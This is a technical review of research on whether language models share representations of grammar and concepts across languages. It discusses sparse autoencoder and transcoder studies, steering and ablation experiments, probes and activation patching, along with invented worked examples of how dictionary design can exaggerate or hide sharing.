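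Despite these objections, the finding that some latents carry grammatical information in many languages still holds, because it does not depend on how many other latents the dictionary contains. The finding that changing a single latent can alter the same grammatical property in several languages also holds, though it was tested in only four languages and at unnatural intervention strengths. The 50% overlap and the fall in accuracy to 61% or 64% are results for these particular dictionaries and probes, not estimates of how much of the model's grammar is shared.

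*Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages* (2025) reports how the ablations affected the accuracy of the probes. The summary on the study's website goes further and describes the ablations as reducing the *model's* ability to predict grammatical properties to near chance.

### Swapping concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million units instead of an SAE, and traced which units influenced the answer.

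Their account divides the task into an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language. They tested it by swapping one part at a time:

- To change the operation, they suppressed the units for opposites and activated units for synonyms, which they had found with an English prompt. The model then produced a suitable synonym in each of the three languages.
- To change the operand, they replaced units for small size with units for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the request.
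- To change the language, they replaced the early-layer units that detect it. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two swaps are stronger evidence of sharing than a list of units that fire in all three languages, because swapping units identified in English changed French and Chinese answers in the expected way. The language swap suggests that the model handles meaning and output language at least partly separately. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports a similar result in much smaller models, where changing a few frequently active language units in the final layers changed the output language.

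However, the units did not all play the same role in each language. Of the 27 units in the groups that Lindsey and colleagues labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to remain in all three simplified diagrams. The shared units for "large" tended to have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese words, and the French and Chinese words relied more on language-specific units. Lindsey and colleagues therefore describe English as the model's default output language, even though the representation is multilingual.

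"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" measures how widely features are shared across languages, using paragraphs on many topics that Claude translated into French and Chinese. It counts a feature as active if it fires anywhere in a paragraph, then computes the Jaccard index between the active features of translations and, for comparison, of unrelated paragraphs. Overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers and low at the beginning and end of the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, which don't share an alphabet.

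Counting over whole paragraphs makes the measure insensitive to word order. The comparison between models is harder to interpret because each model needs its own transcoder. If the smaller model's transcoder split concepts more finely, or reconstructed Chinese less well, the measured overlap would be lower for that model even if both models shared concepts across languages equally.

Lindsey and colleagues say their estimate of how far mechanisms generalize is a lower bound, because feature splitting can divide one mechanism between several units. That follows if splitting is the only error. Merging would raise the estimate, although it should be less common with 30 million units than in a small dictionary.

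"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of the successes. The transcoder does not explain how the model directs its attention between tokens, although one of the main steps from "opposite" to "large" seems to work through attention. Anthropic adds in its summary that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

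### Slang in nine languages

Informal language is a harder test than opposites because slang differs so much between cultures. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for latents for informal register in Gemma-2-9B-IT, using public dictionaries of 131,072 latents at layers 9 and 20. They chose English, Hebrew and Russian words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire" and "sick". A latent that responded only to the word itself would activate equally often on both meanings.

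For each language, they ranked latents by how much more often they fired on the slang uses than on the literal ones, and kept the top 100:

| Latents in the top 100 of | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three languages | 9 | 10 |
| Exactly two | 32 | 30 |
| Only one | 209 | 210 |

The shared group is small but unlikely to be a coincidence. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, an average of 0.74 latents appeared in all three lists, and the most in any one shuffle was seven.

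Many latents appear in only one language's list, but this is weaker evidence of language-specific slang concepts. Five words supplied 78.5% of the Hebrew slang examples, compared with 22.6% in English, so a latent that responds to the slang meaning of one common Hebrew word could easily appear only in the Hebrew list. The dictionary may also have split a general slang latent by language or topic at this width, and the study did not compare widths.

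Kialy and colleagues then averaged the decoder directions of the ten shared latents at layer 20 and added the result to the residual stream as the model completed sentences. GPT-4o-mini rated the completions for formality. Increasing the steering strength made the text less formal in all nine languages tested, six of which had not been used to choose the latents. Across those six (German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic), the average formality score fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal.

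Vectors made from ten random latents had almost no effect on formality in English or German, so the change was not a general result of disturbing the model. The formality ratings are less certain in some languages. They correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for English but only 0.37 for Russian, and the held-out languages other than German had no human check.

The researchers also took latents that were in the top 100 for exactly two of the three source languages and used them to steer the model in the third. These latents reduced formality there too, even though the count had excluded them from the group shared by all three languages.

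About 10% of the steered completions switched language, mostly to English. Many of the latents, including some that distinguished slang from literal uses only in Hebrew or Russian, also promoted English words such as "dudes" and "vibes". Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the shared directions may be partly anchored in English rather than neutral between languages.

### Latents that recur but have little effect

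A latent can be active in the same task in several languages without contributing much to it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, tested this with translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B, using dictionaries of about 16,000 latents per layer. They looked for latents that were strongly active at key points in a translation prompt, such as just before the source text, and whose ablation changed the model's state in a consistent direction. They repeated the search in four settings:

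- English to Chinese, with instructions in English
- Chinese to English, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in Chinese
- Chinese to Japanese, with instructions in English

In each model, 22 latents passed in all four settings (the equal numbers are a coincidence). The researchers then ablated each latent or doubled its activation, and measured the change in translation quality with COMET. They expected that doubling a latent that starts translation would raise the score and ablating it would lower the score.

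Only one latent in each model clearly did so. Doubling the Gemma 2 latent raised COMET by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and ablating it lowered COMET by 0.5 to 5.9 points. In a wider test of 23 combinations of source, target and instruction language, doubling it helped and ablating it hurt in every case. The corresponding Gemma 3 latent had these effects in 22 of the 23.

These latents seem to affect whether the model translates at all. Gemma 2 failed to produce a translation 36% of the time when given English text to translate into Chinese. Doubling the latent reduced the failure rate to 22%, and ablating it raised the rate to 53%, often because the model commented on the text or gave advice instead. Doubling the latent had little effect on summarization or finding names in text, so it does not simply improve the model's work in other languages.

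The result is a good reason not to treat recurrence as proof of function, but the other 21 latents may still have a causal role. Ablating one of them, in layer 12 of Gemma 3, lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, the largest drop in that model. The latent failed the test because doubling it also lowered the score. The model clearly depends on it in all four settings, even if it does not turn translation on or off.

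### What a successful edit establishes

When steering works in several languages, it shows that later layers respond to the added direction in those languages, but not that this is the only direction that represents the concept or that the model normally uses it in each language.

Suppose a model has separate unit-length plural directions for English and Turkish, with a cosine of $c$ between them, and later layers use only the Turkish one in Turkish text. Adding the English direction with strength $s$ changes the component along the Turkish direction by $sc$. The edit therefore works in Turkish if it is $1/c$ times as strong as an edit with the Turkish direction would need to be. That is only 1.25 times as strong for a cosine of 0.8, and four times as strong even for a cosine of 0.25.

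Researchers often use strengths in this range. Lindsey and colleagues applied the synonym units at six times their normal activation, and Brinkmann and colleagues set latents to multiples of their highest recorded value. At such strengths, a successful intervention alone does little to distinguish one shared direction from two somewhat similar ones.

The intervention strength needed in each language is more informative. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the synonym swap began to work at about four times the normal activation in all three languages, including English, where the units came from. If the French and Chinese directions had a much lower cosine with the English one, the swap should have needed a higher activation in those languages. This is some of the better evidence for a shared direction, though it covers only one task. But Brinkmann and colleagues needed different values for different languages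 in their translation edits. The directions might differ, or some languages might need a stronger intervention to change the same grammatical property.

Steering can also make a language-specific latent look shared. In the invented model of plurals, where later layers read the same direction $\mathbf{p}$ in every language, a dictionary may have an English plural latent along $\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{p}$. This latent never fires on Turkish, but adding its direction to the activations on Turkish text adds $\mathbf{p}$, which makes the output more plural, and an equal amount of $\mathbf{e}$, which pushes the output toward English. A researcher would see an effect in both languages and might call the latent multilingual, although only $\mathbf{p}$ is shared. Such latents would produce switches to English like those in the slang experiment, but those switches could also come from a general preference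 for English in the model's output.

Steering results are therefore more direct evidence of whether the model shares a direction across languages than of whether the dictionary has a shared latent. They still depend on how well the dictionary represents that direction, and *Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that this makes steering with English-only dictionaries brittle.

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a latent for inputs where that latent normally fires. Ablating a general latent is therefore uninformative in a language where absorption stops it from firing, which is why the absorption metric identifies whichever latent has the largest ablation effect.

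### How splitting weakens each latent's effect

When several latents carry a concept together, ablating them one at a time can make all of them look unimportant. Suppose that the plural direction adds 4 points to a model's preference for a plural verb over a singular one, and that the rest of the sentence favours the singular by 1 point. The model prefers the plural by 3. The table shows what happens if the dictionary divides the direction equally between latents that fire together:

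| Latents carrying the plural | Plural's lead after ablating one | Verb after ablating one | Plural's lead after ablating all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | Singular | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | Plural | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | Plural | −1 |
| 10 | 2.6 | Plural | −1 |

The model relies on the plural direction equally in every row. With one latent, ablation changes the verb. With two or more, ablating any single latent leaves the verb unchanged, so counting changed verbs shows no effect. The ablation still shifts the model's preference between verb forms, by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the number of latents.

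Splitting by language also weakens the average effect. If 20 languages each have their own plural latent, ablating the Turkish one changes only Turkish, so the latent looks entirely language-specific. Averaged over all 20 languages, the effect is a twentieth of what ablating a shared latent would have. If the Turkish latent's decoder direction is $\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{p}$, ablating it also removes $\mathbf{t}$, the signal that the text isTurkish, so the translation might get worse for reasons unrelated to plurals.

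This could affect the search for translation latents, because Nguyen and colleagues changed only one latent at a time. They acknowledge that the other 21 may contribute jointly, and their figures for Gemma 3 partly support this. In all four settings, six latents besides the main one raised COMET when doubled and lowered it when ablated. Most of the changes were under 1 point, and the largest was 3. If the signs were random and independent, a latent would have a 1 in 256 chance of this pattern. They aren't fully independent, since the settings reuse the same sentences in different languages, but six out of 21 is still a lot. In Gemma 2, none of the other latents had the pattern.

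The six latents are in layers 18 to 30, so some may carry the same signal at successive depths instead of dividing it within one layer. Ablating or doubling them together would show how much they add. Repeating the experiment with Gemma 3's 262,000-latent dictionaries would also help, since the main latent might itself split at that size.

Dilution can also lower the overlap that Brinkmann and colleagues measured. If a dictionary divided English plurals among ten narrow latents but covered Turkish plurals with one general latent, each English latent would have a smaller average effect and might fall outside the top 32. The English and Turkish lists would then overlap less even if the model used the same direction for both languages. Such uneven splitting is plausible because their dictionaries were trained on much more English text.

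### What the reconstruction error can hide

Interventions on latents cannot change the part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Researchers normally leave this reconstruction error in place when they ablate latents, so that the model keeps working. If the error contains part of the plural direction, the model still has access to that part after every plural latent has been ablated.

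Ablation can create a false difference between languages when a dictionary reconstructs a feature better in one language than in another. Suppose that a model uses the same direction for plurals in English and Turkish, and that at least 30% of the plural component must remain for it to choose a plural verb. If a dictionary reconstructs 90% of the component in English but only 60% in Turkish, ablating all the plural latents leaves 10% in English and 40% in Turkish. The model then switches to singular verbs in English but still chooses plural verbs in Turkish. A researcher might wrongly conclude that Turkish plurals rely on a separate mechanism.

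*Language Defaults Before Content* reports an effect that latents fail to reproduce. The study copied the residual stream at the last token of the prompt from a translation that a model did well into one that it did badly. In Gemma 3 4B, copying the state around layers 15 and 16 from a translation into English made the model write English, even when the state came from an unrelated sentence. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of state worked about as well, so a single direction was enough. With these interventions, 76% to 97% of the outputs were in English.

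The study then tested whether steering with latents could produce the same switch, using dictionaries of 16,000 and 262,000 latents. It removed latents associated with the original language, added latents associated with English, or did both. The share of English output stayed at its usual level of 0% to 5%, even at four times the normal steering strength. Together, the decoder directions of the 50 most relevant latents accounted for only about half of the switching direction's squared length at layers 15 and 16, compared with 80% at layer 13. Using 100 latents instead of 50 raised the layer 15 figure only from 48% to 54%.

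A researcher who tested only latents might have concluded that the model has no such language switch at those layers. The direction might be partly in the reconstruction error, or spread over so many latents that the selected ones capture too little of it.

Around layers 24 and 25, the 50 most relevant latents accounted for 91% to 95% of the difference between closely related output languages, such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk. But changing those latents at the last token did not switch the output from one language to the other. Even copying the whole state switched it in only 6% to 7% of cases, so the output language is probably determined elsewhere, or by information from several tokens.

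Reconstruction quality limits how much a failed intervention can show. The study measures fidelity as 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error's length to the activation's length. For Gemma, fidelity was between 0.90 and 0.96, so the error was 4% to 10% as long as the activation. A concept direction may be a similarly small part of an activation. If a plural component made up 5% of the activation's length, an error of the same length could contain all of it.

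Fidelity was much lower for the public dictionaries of the other two models, at 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama-3.1-8B. At 0.26, the error was about three-quarters as long as the activation. Because of this low fidelity, the study could not run the language-switching test on latents in Llama. Copying whole states, which needs no dictionary, did switch the language in that model.

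## How to test whether the sharing lies in the model or in the dictionary

Ordinary dictionaries make sharing hard to judge, partly because they tend to lose a general latent once they have narrower ones. Two newer designs try to keep both. They solve part of the problem but can make languages appear to share a concept when they don't. A test therefore needs several kinds of dictionary and some methods that don't use a dictionary.

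### Dictionaries that keep general and narrow latents

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B have 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 activations and keeps only the strongest ones in the batch.
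2. The first 2,048 latents reconstruct the model's activation on their own, which gives a first squared error.
3. The next 4,096 latents add their contributions, which gives a second error.
4. The other three groups do the same in turn.
5. The loss is the sum of the five errors, plus a small term that revives latents that have stopped firing.

Leaving out that last term, and writing $M$ for the set of five sizes, the loss is

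$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2$$

A latent in the first group affects all five errors, while one in the last group affects only the fifth. This discourages absorption. Suppose the first group has a Turkish latent along $\mathbf{t}$ and a plural latent along $\mathbf{p}$, and the second group has a Turkish plural latent along $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{p}$. At *kitaplar*, an ordinary dictionary can fire one latent, the Turkish plural one, instead of two. In the Matryoshka SAE, the first group would then have no active latent to reconstruct the word from, and the first error would rise from 0 to 2. Absorption would lower the total loss only if having one fewer active latent reduced the rest of the loss by more than 2. If all three latents were in the same group, however, they would affect the same errors, and absorption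 would lower the loss as it does in an ordinary dictionary.

The method worked on a small model trained on children's stories. When an ordinary dictionary grew from 300 to 1,000 latents, a general latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" because a new latent for that name fired on it instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general latent for female words that still fired on the name. The table compares Matryoshka and ordinary batch TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40, using the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues.

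| | Matryoshka | Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The cost is a slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time.

The Tree SAE, which Cao and colleagues released in May 2026, assigns each narrow latent a parent. A child $c$ can fire only when its parent $p$ does:

$$f_c^*(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} f_c(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if } f_p^*(\mathbf{x}) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

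Training also uses a nested loss like the one above, and it periodically moves dead children (those that never fire) to parents with more error left to explain. On GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and they reconstructed activations better. They had more dead latents than other designs.

Neither paper tests whether a concept keeps one latent across languages. The absorption and splitting results are for first letters in English. Multilingual studies already use dictionaries of this kind, though. Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's public set for the Gemma 3 models, was trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. Nguyen and colleagues used it to search for translation latents in Gemma 3. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) used it with 500 sets of translated FLORES-200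 sentences to pick three latents associated with each target language. That study also used a batch TopK dictionary for a Qwen model, but that dictionary was eight times as wide. Because the models and widths both differ, comparing the two dictionaries would not isolate the effect of the nested loss.

### How a forced hierarchy can imitate sharing

A Matryoshka SAE's smallest dictionary has to reconstruct everything with few latents, which encourages it to merge related features. Suppose a model has separate plural directions for English, Turkish and Chinese, all of length 1 and with a cosine of $c$ between any two, and the smallest dictionary has only one latent for all three. If the languages are equally common, a latent along the average of the three directions leaves an average squared error of $2(1-c)/3$. A latent that matches one language exactly leaves an average squared error of $2(1-c^2)/3$,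 which is larger whenever $c$ is between 0 and 1. Even at $c = 0.2$, where most people would call the directions separate, the averaged latent has the lower error (0.53 against 0.64).

An ordinary dictionary of 65,536 latents could give each language's plural direction its own latent and would not need the average of those directions. The Matryoshka SAE needs the average for its smallest dictionary, and can use later latents to correct it for each language. The result is a general plural latent that fires in all three languages, plus narrower latents. A model with one shared plural direction could produce the same pattern of latents.

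In a Tree SAE, the firing rule has a similar effect. If training places a Turkish plural latent under a general plural latent, the general one is active, even if only weakly, whenever the Turkish one is. Weak firing can be enough to link unrelated latents, as happened with the latents for times of day and political parties.

Cao and colleagues therefore also require the decoder directions of parent and child to align with a linear probe for the child's concept. This should exclude unrelated pairs like the one above, but it may not detect merging. At $c = 0.2$, the averaged plural latent would have a cosine of 0.68 with each language's own direction, so it could easily pass.

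Ordinary dictionaries tend to exaggerate splitting, while nested ones may exaggerate sharing. Training both on the same activations would show how much a result depends on the dictionary's design.

### Changing one setting at a time

To run this test on grammatical plural, a researcher could mark the singular and plural nouns in the same FLORES-200 sentences in each language, choose a layer, and decide in advance what counts as a feature firing. The researcher could then train a reference dictionary and several variants, each differing from it in only one of width, L0, language mix or random seed.

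Public dictionaries can cover some of these tests. Gemma Scope 2 offers a range of widths and L0 values at four depths in each model, with up to a million latents for the residual stream. Varying the language mix requires training new dictionaries, as in *Multilingual Steering by Design*.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of multilingual candidates they got from the same model depended on the dictionary's L0. For Gemma 3, they could choose between public dictionaries with the same width but a low or high L0. In a preliminary test, only four latents from the low-L0 version passed their consistency filter, about a tenth as many as from the high-L0 version. They used the high-L0 version for the main study.

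### How much changes with the seed alone

Any difference between two dictionaries has to be compared with the difference that chance produces. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

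This measure gave the 30% overlap in Llama 3 8B. For two SAEs with 32,768 latents in Pythia-160M, the overlap was 42%. Across nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Overlap fell with greater width or L0 and rose with longer training, so a study needs a separate baseline for each setting. The original Gemma Scope can't provide one because, according to what its developers told Paulo and Belrose, all its SAEs started from the same seed.

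Suppose that an English-heavy dictionary and a balanced one share 36% of their latents, while two balanced dictionaries with different seeds share 42%. The small gap between these figures suggests that the language mix has much less effect than the 36% alone would imply. For a single concept, such as the plural, it is more useful to count the languages in which the best latent for it fires. If five seeds give 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3 languages at one width, and 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1 at a larger one, the width probably matters. If the larger width instead gives 3, 1, 2, 3 and 1, five seeds are too few to tell.

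Latents that fail to recur across training runs may still carry real information. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. About 52% of the latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less often than the stable ones, and removing them harmed the model's predictions less. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of the unstable latents, compared with 11% of the stable ones. A latent for the Turkish ending *-ler* fits this profile, so language-specific latents may recur less often than general ones even when the model uses the information.

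The unstable latents differed between runs but spanned similar subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features each had their own direction and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but the latents for the other 20 had about a one in four chance of reappearing with another seed. If the plural directions of 20 languages lay close to a plane, one seed might group Turkish with Finnish and another might group it with Chinese. The two dictionaries would then seem to disagree if we compared individual latents, even though comparing the planes would show that they agree.

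Recurrence has limits as evidence, too. If every run uses the same English-heavy text, the resulting bias will recur with every seed.

Reproducibility may be a larger problem for rare languages. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For a batch TopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. The reconstructions came close to the reference's with much less data.

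A language with 1% of a 500-million-token corpus contributes 5 million tokens. Its latents may therefore be far from stable even if the dictionary reconstructs it well, though Ghosh and colleagues reduced the whole corpus rather than one language's share of it. Their figures might also have been lower with different seeds, because two of the three matched pairs they list have the same index number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights.

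### Probing with one latent or two

A k-sparse probe is a classifier that can use only $k$ latents. To test for splitting, a researcher finds the latent that best predicts whether a noun is plural, then checks whether adding a second improves the prediction much. Chanin and colleagues counted a first-letter feature as split if adding another latent to the probe raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. To test multilingual features, the researcher should run the probe on each language alone and on all of them together.

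An invented example uses a dictionary and 100 plural and 100 singular nouns in each of English, Turkish and Chinese. A general latent fires on 90 of the English plurals, 4 of the Turkish and 85 of the Chinese. A second latent fires on 88 of the 96 Turkish plurals that the general latent misses. Neither fires on singular nouns, and a probe predicts "plural" whenever at least one of its latents fires.

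| Nouns tested | Best single latent | F1 with one latent | F1 with both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | General | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Turkish | Turkish | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Chinese | General | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| All three | General | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.19 |

One latent is enough for each language on its own, but the three languages together need two, so the split follows language. If English alone had needed a second latent, the dictionary might have split plurals in another way, such as into regular and irregular forms.

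Researchers should report which latents the probe chose as well as its score, because two dictionaries can give similar scores with different latents. Ghosh and colleagues found that the accuracy of one-latent probes was much the same whether the SAE had been trained on 5 million tokens or 500 million, although few of the latents matched. Researchers should also train a probe on the full activation in each language. If that probe can't identify Chinese plurals either, a low score for the latents doesn't mean that the dictionary is at fault.

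### Decoder directions and missed plurals

The probe shows that the dictionary has split the plural by language, and the decoder directions help to show whether the resulting latents share a component. A strong language component can make two plural latents look unrelated, as the cosine formula for per-language latents shows. A researcher can estimate this component from singular nouns. For Turkish, for example, it is the average activation on Turkish nouns minus the average over all languages. If the model has one plural direction, the directions that remain after subtracting each language's component from its plural latent should be nearly parallel. Pairs of unrelated latents, treated in the same way, provide a baseline.

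The meaning of a low cosine also depends on the type of dictionary. In an ordinary dictionary, a Turkish plural latent that fires alone has to include the plural direction, whereas in a Tree SAE the general parent supplies that direction and the child only needs to add the rest. Cao and colleagues measured an average absolute cosine of 0.044 between parents and children in one of their Tree SAEs. A general plural latent and a Turkish one could therefore be almost perpendicular in such a dictionary and still belong to the same concept.

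A parallel corpus is especially useful for studying the plurals that a general latent misses. If the latent misses the same sentences in every language, the cause is probably their content. In the invented dictionary, the general latent misses 121 plurals, 96 (79%) of which are Turkish. Shuffling the language labels within each set of translations would show how often chance alone produces such a concentration. Script controls are still necessary because the misses could depend on the alphabet rather than the language.

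The next step is to check which latents fire on those 96 nouns. If a Turkish latent fires and the absorption metric shows that it carries the plural direction, the dictionary has probably moved a shared direction into a narrower latent. If no such latent fires on a noun, the plural may be in the reconstruction error, or the model may not represent it at that word.

### A probe trained in one language and tested in another

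The simplest test without a dictionary is to train a linear probe to recognise English plurals and apply it to Turkish. This avoids the effects of width, L0 and the dictionary's language mix. But the probe can be accurate on Turkish even if the two languages use different directions.

Suppose the plural part of an activation has length 1 in both languages, and other variation along the English probe's direction is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the English and Turkish plural directions have a cosine of $c$, the averages for Turkish singulars and plurals are $c$ apart along the probe's direction. With a threshold halfway between them, the probe's accuracy on Turkish is $\Phi(c/0.4)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

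| Cosine between the plural directions | Accuracy of the English probe on Turkish |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 99% |
| 0.8 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 69% |
| 0 | 50% |

In this example, an accuracy of 98% corresponds to a cosine of 0.8, so it doesn't prove that there is a single direction. The distance between Turkish singulars and plurals is more informative. Dividing the distance along the English direction by the distance along the Turkish one gives $c$ directly in this example.

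The probe's threshold can cause the opposite error. If Turkish activations as a whole lie further along the probe's direction than English ones, the probe may classify every Turkish noun as plural, even though the plural direction is the same in both languages. Setting the threshold separately for each language avoids this.

Well-chosen examples can also show what the probe has learned. In *üç kitap* ("three books"), a probe that tracks meaning should classify *kitap* as plural, while one that tracks grammatical form should classify it as singular. Probe results can't show that later layers use the information, so a researcher has to intervene in the model to test that.

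### Moving concepts between languages

*Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used activation patching to copy the model's activations from one translation prompt into another. Each prompt gave five example word translations and then a new word to translate.

In the first experiment, the source prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German to Italian, and the target prompt asked it to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from the source to the target, one layer at a time. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

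| Layer patched | Answer to the target prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| Later layers | "Book" in Italian |

At the last token, the model determines the output language before the concept. This order fits a model that represents the two separately, but also one that computes a German or French version of the concept and then translates it.

To decide between these accounts, Dumas and colleagues replaced the activations at the word to be translated. With activations from a single source prompt, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", as both accounts predict. They then averaged the activations for the same concept from five prompts, in which the word was in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian. Averaging should preserve the concept if it is separate from the language, but make translation harder if the two are entangled.

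The average made the correct Chinese word more likely. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not have this effect. The researchers saw the same improvement in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and the multilingual Aya 23 8B.

One possible objection is that one of the five source words was already in Chinese, the language of the answer. To partly address this, the researchers averaged a concept's activations over prompts in Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean, and had Llama 2 7B write an English definition from the average. These definitions were about as close to the reference definitions as those the model wrote when given the English word.

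This is strong evidence that the languages share something the model can use, and no dictionary could have produced it. It is weaker evidence for a single shared direction. Suppose that every language has its own direction for "book", with a cosine of 0.5 between any two. The German direction has a cosine of 0.5 with the French one, which the target prompt would normally contain. The average of the directions for five languages other than French has a cosine of 0.65 with the French one, because averaging partly cancels the parts specific to each language. Averaging could therefore help even if the model had a separate but similar direction for each language.

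The experiments also used simple, mostly concrete words in a translation task, where the model has to connect languages. They don't show that the model uses the same representation when writing ordinary Turkish, or that the result extends to grammar. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not study concepts specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods.

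A similar test for plurals would take the average difference between activations at English plural and singular nouns and add it to the activations at Turkish singular nouns. Adding the Turkish difference instead would provide a comparison. The reported result would be the English difference's effect on the choice of verb or ending, divided by the Turkish difference's effect. Both differences should be added at their natural strength, because a large enough push along a merely similar direction would also change that choice.

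### An invented example at three widths

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how these tests work together. Three models represent plurals differently, and a researcher trains dictionaries of three widths on each. The training text has equal amounts of English, Turkish and Chinese, and each width has a suitable L0. In every model, the plural part of an activation has length 1, and the figures ignore the language component. The first row is what the researcher wants to find out.

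| | Shared direction | Similar directions | Separate directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between any two languages' plural directions | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Plural latents at width 4,096 | One, for all three languages | One, for all three languages | One per language |
| At width 32,768 | One for English and Chinese, one for Turkish | One per language | One per language |
| At width 262,144 | One per language | One per language | Several per language |
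| Squared error in the plural part at width 4,096 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Distance between Turkish singulars and plurals for the English probe, relative to the Turkish probe | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Effect of the English difference in Turkish, relative to the Turkish difference | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the first model, the wider dictionaries split a direction that the languages share. The per-language latents barely improve the reconstruction, because the single latent at width 4,096 left an error of only 0.02. The English probe and English difference work almost as well in Turkish as the Turkish ones.

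The second model shows merging. Its smallest dictionary also has a single plural latent, but it leaves an error of 0.27, which disappears when each language has its own plural latent. SAE stitching could detect this drop in error. The other two tests also show that the directions are only partly the same.

The third model's directions differ so much that merging them would save very little, so even the smallest dictionary has three plural latents. The English probe hardly works in Turkish, and adding the English difference has almost no effect.

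Counting latents would not reliably distinguish the first two models. Both go from one plural latent at the smallest width to one per language at the largest. They differ at intermediate widths, but which language splits off first could depend on the seed or on small differences in frequency. A researcher who tested the first model at only one width could conclude that sharing is complete (at 4,096), partial (at 32,768) or absent (at 262,144).

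### Results that remain ambiguous

Suppose the second model gave the same results except that the English difference worked just as well in Turkish as the Turkish one, with a relative effect of 1.0 instead of 0.60. That would happen if later layers used only the component shared by the three plural directions. Whether the model would then have one plural concept or three is partly a matter of definition. It would have a shared component that controls the grammar, and language-specific components that may do something else.

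A single plural latent at every width is also ambiguous. The model may have one direction, or even the widest dictionary may have been trained on too little Turkish to learn a separate latent. Training the dictionaries on more Turkish would help distinguish these explanations, and so would the English probe.

If the English probe works well in Turkish but adding the English difference does nothing, the model may carry the information without using it, or the researcher may have intervened at the wrong layer or word. Adding the Turkish difference at the same place helps distinguish these cases. If that also does nothing, the experiment provides little evidence about sharing.

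Chinese adds another complication because most of its nouns have no plural marking. If a general plural latent never fires on Chinese nouns and the English probe fails on them, the model might have a separate Chinese direction, or it might not represent number at the noun at all. A probe trained on Chinese can help distinguish these possibilities. If it succeeds, Chinese probably has its own direction. If it also fails, the model may not represent number at that position.
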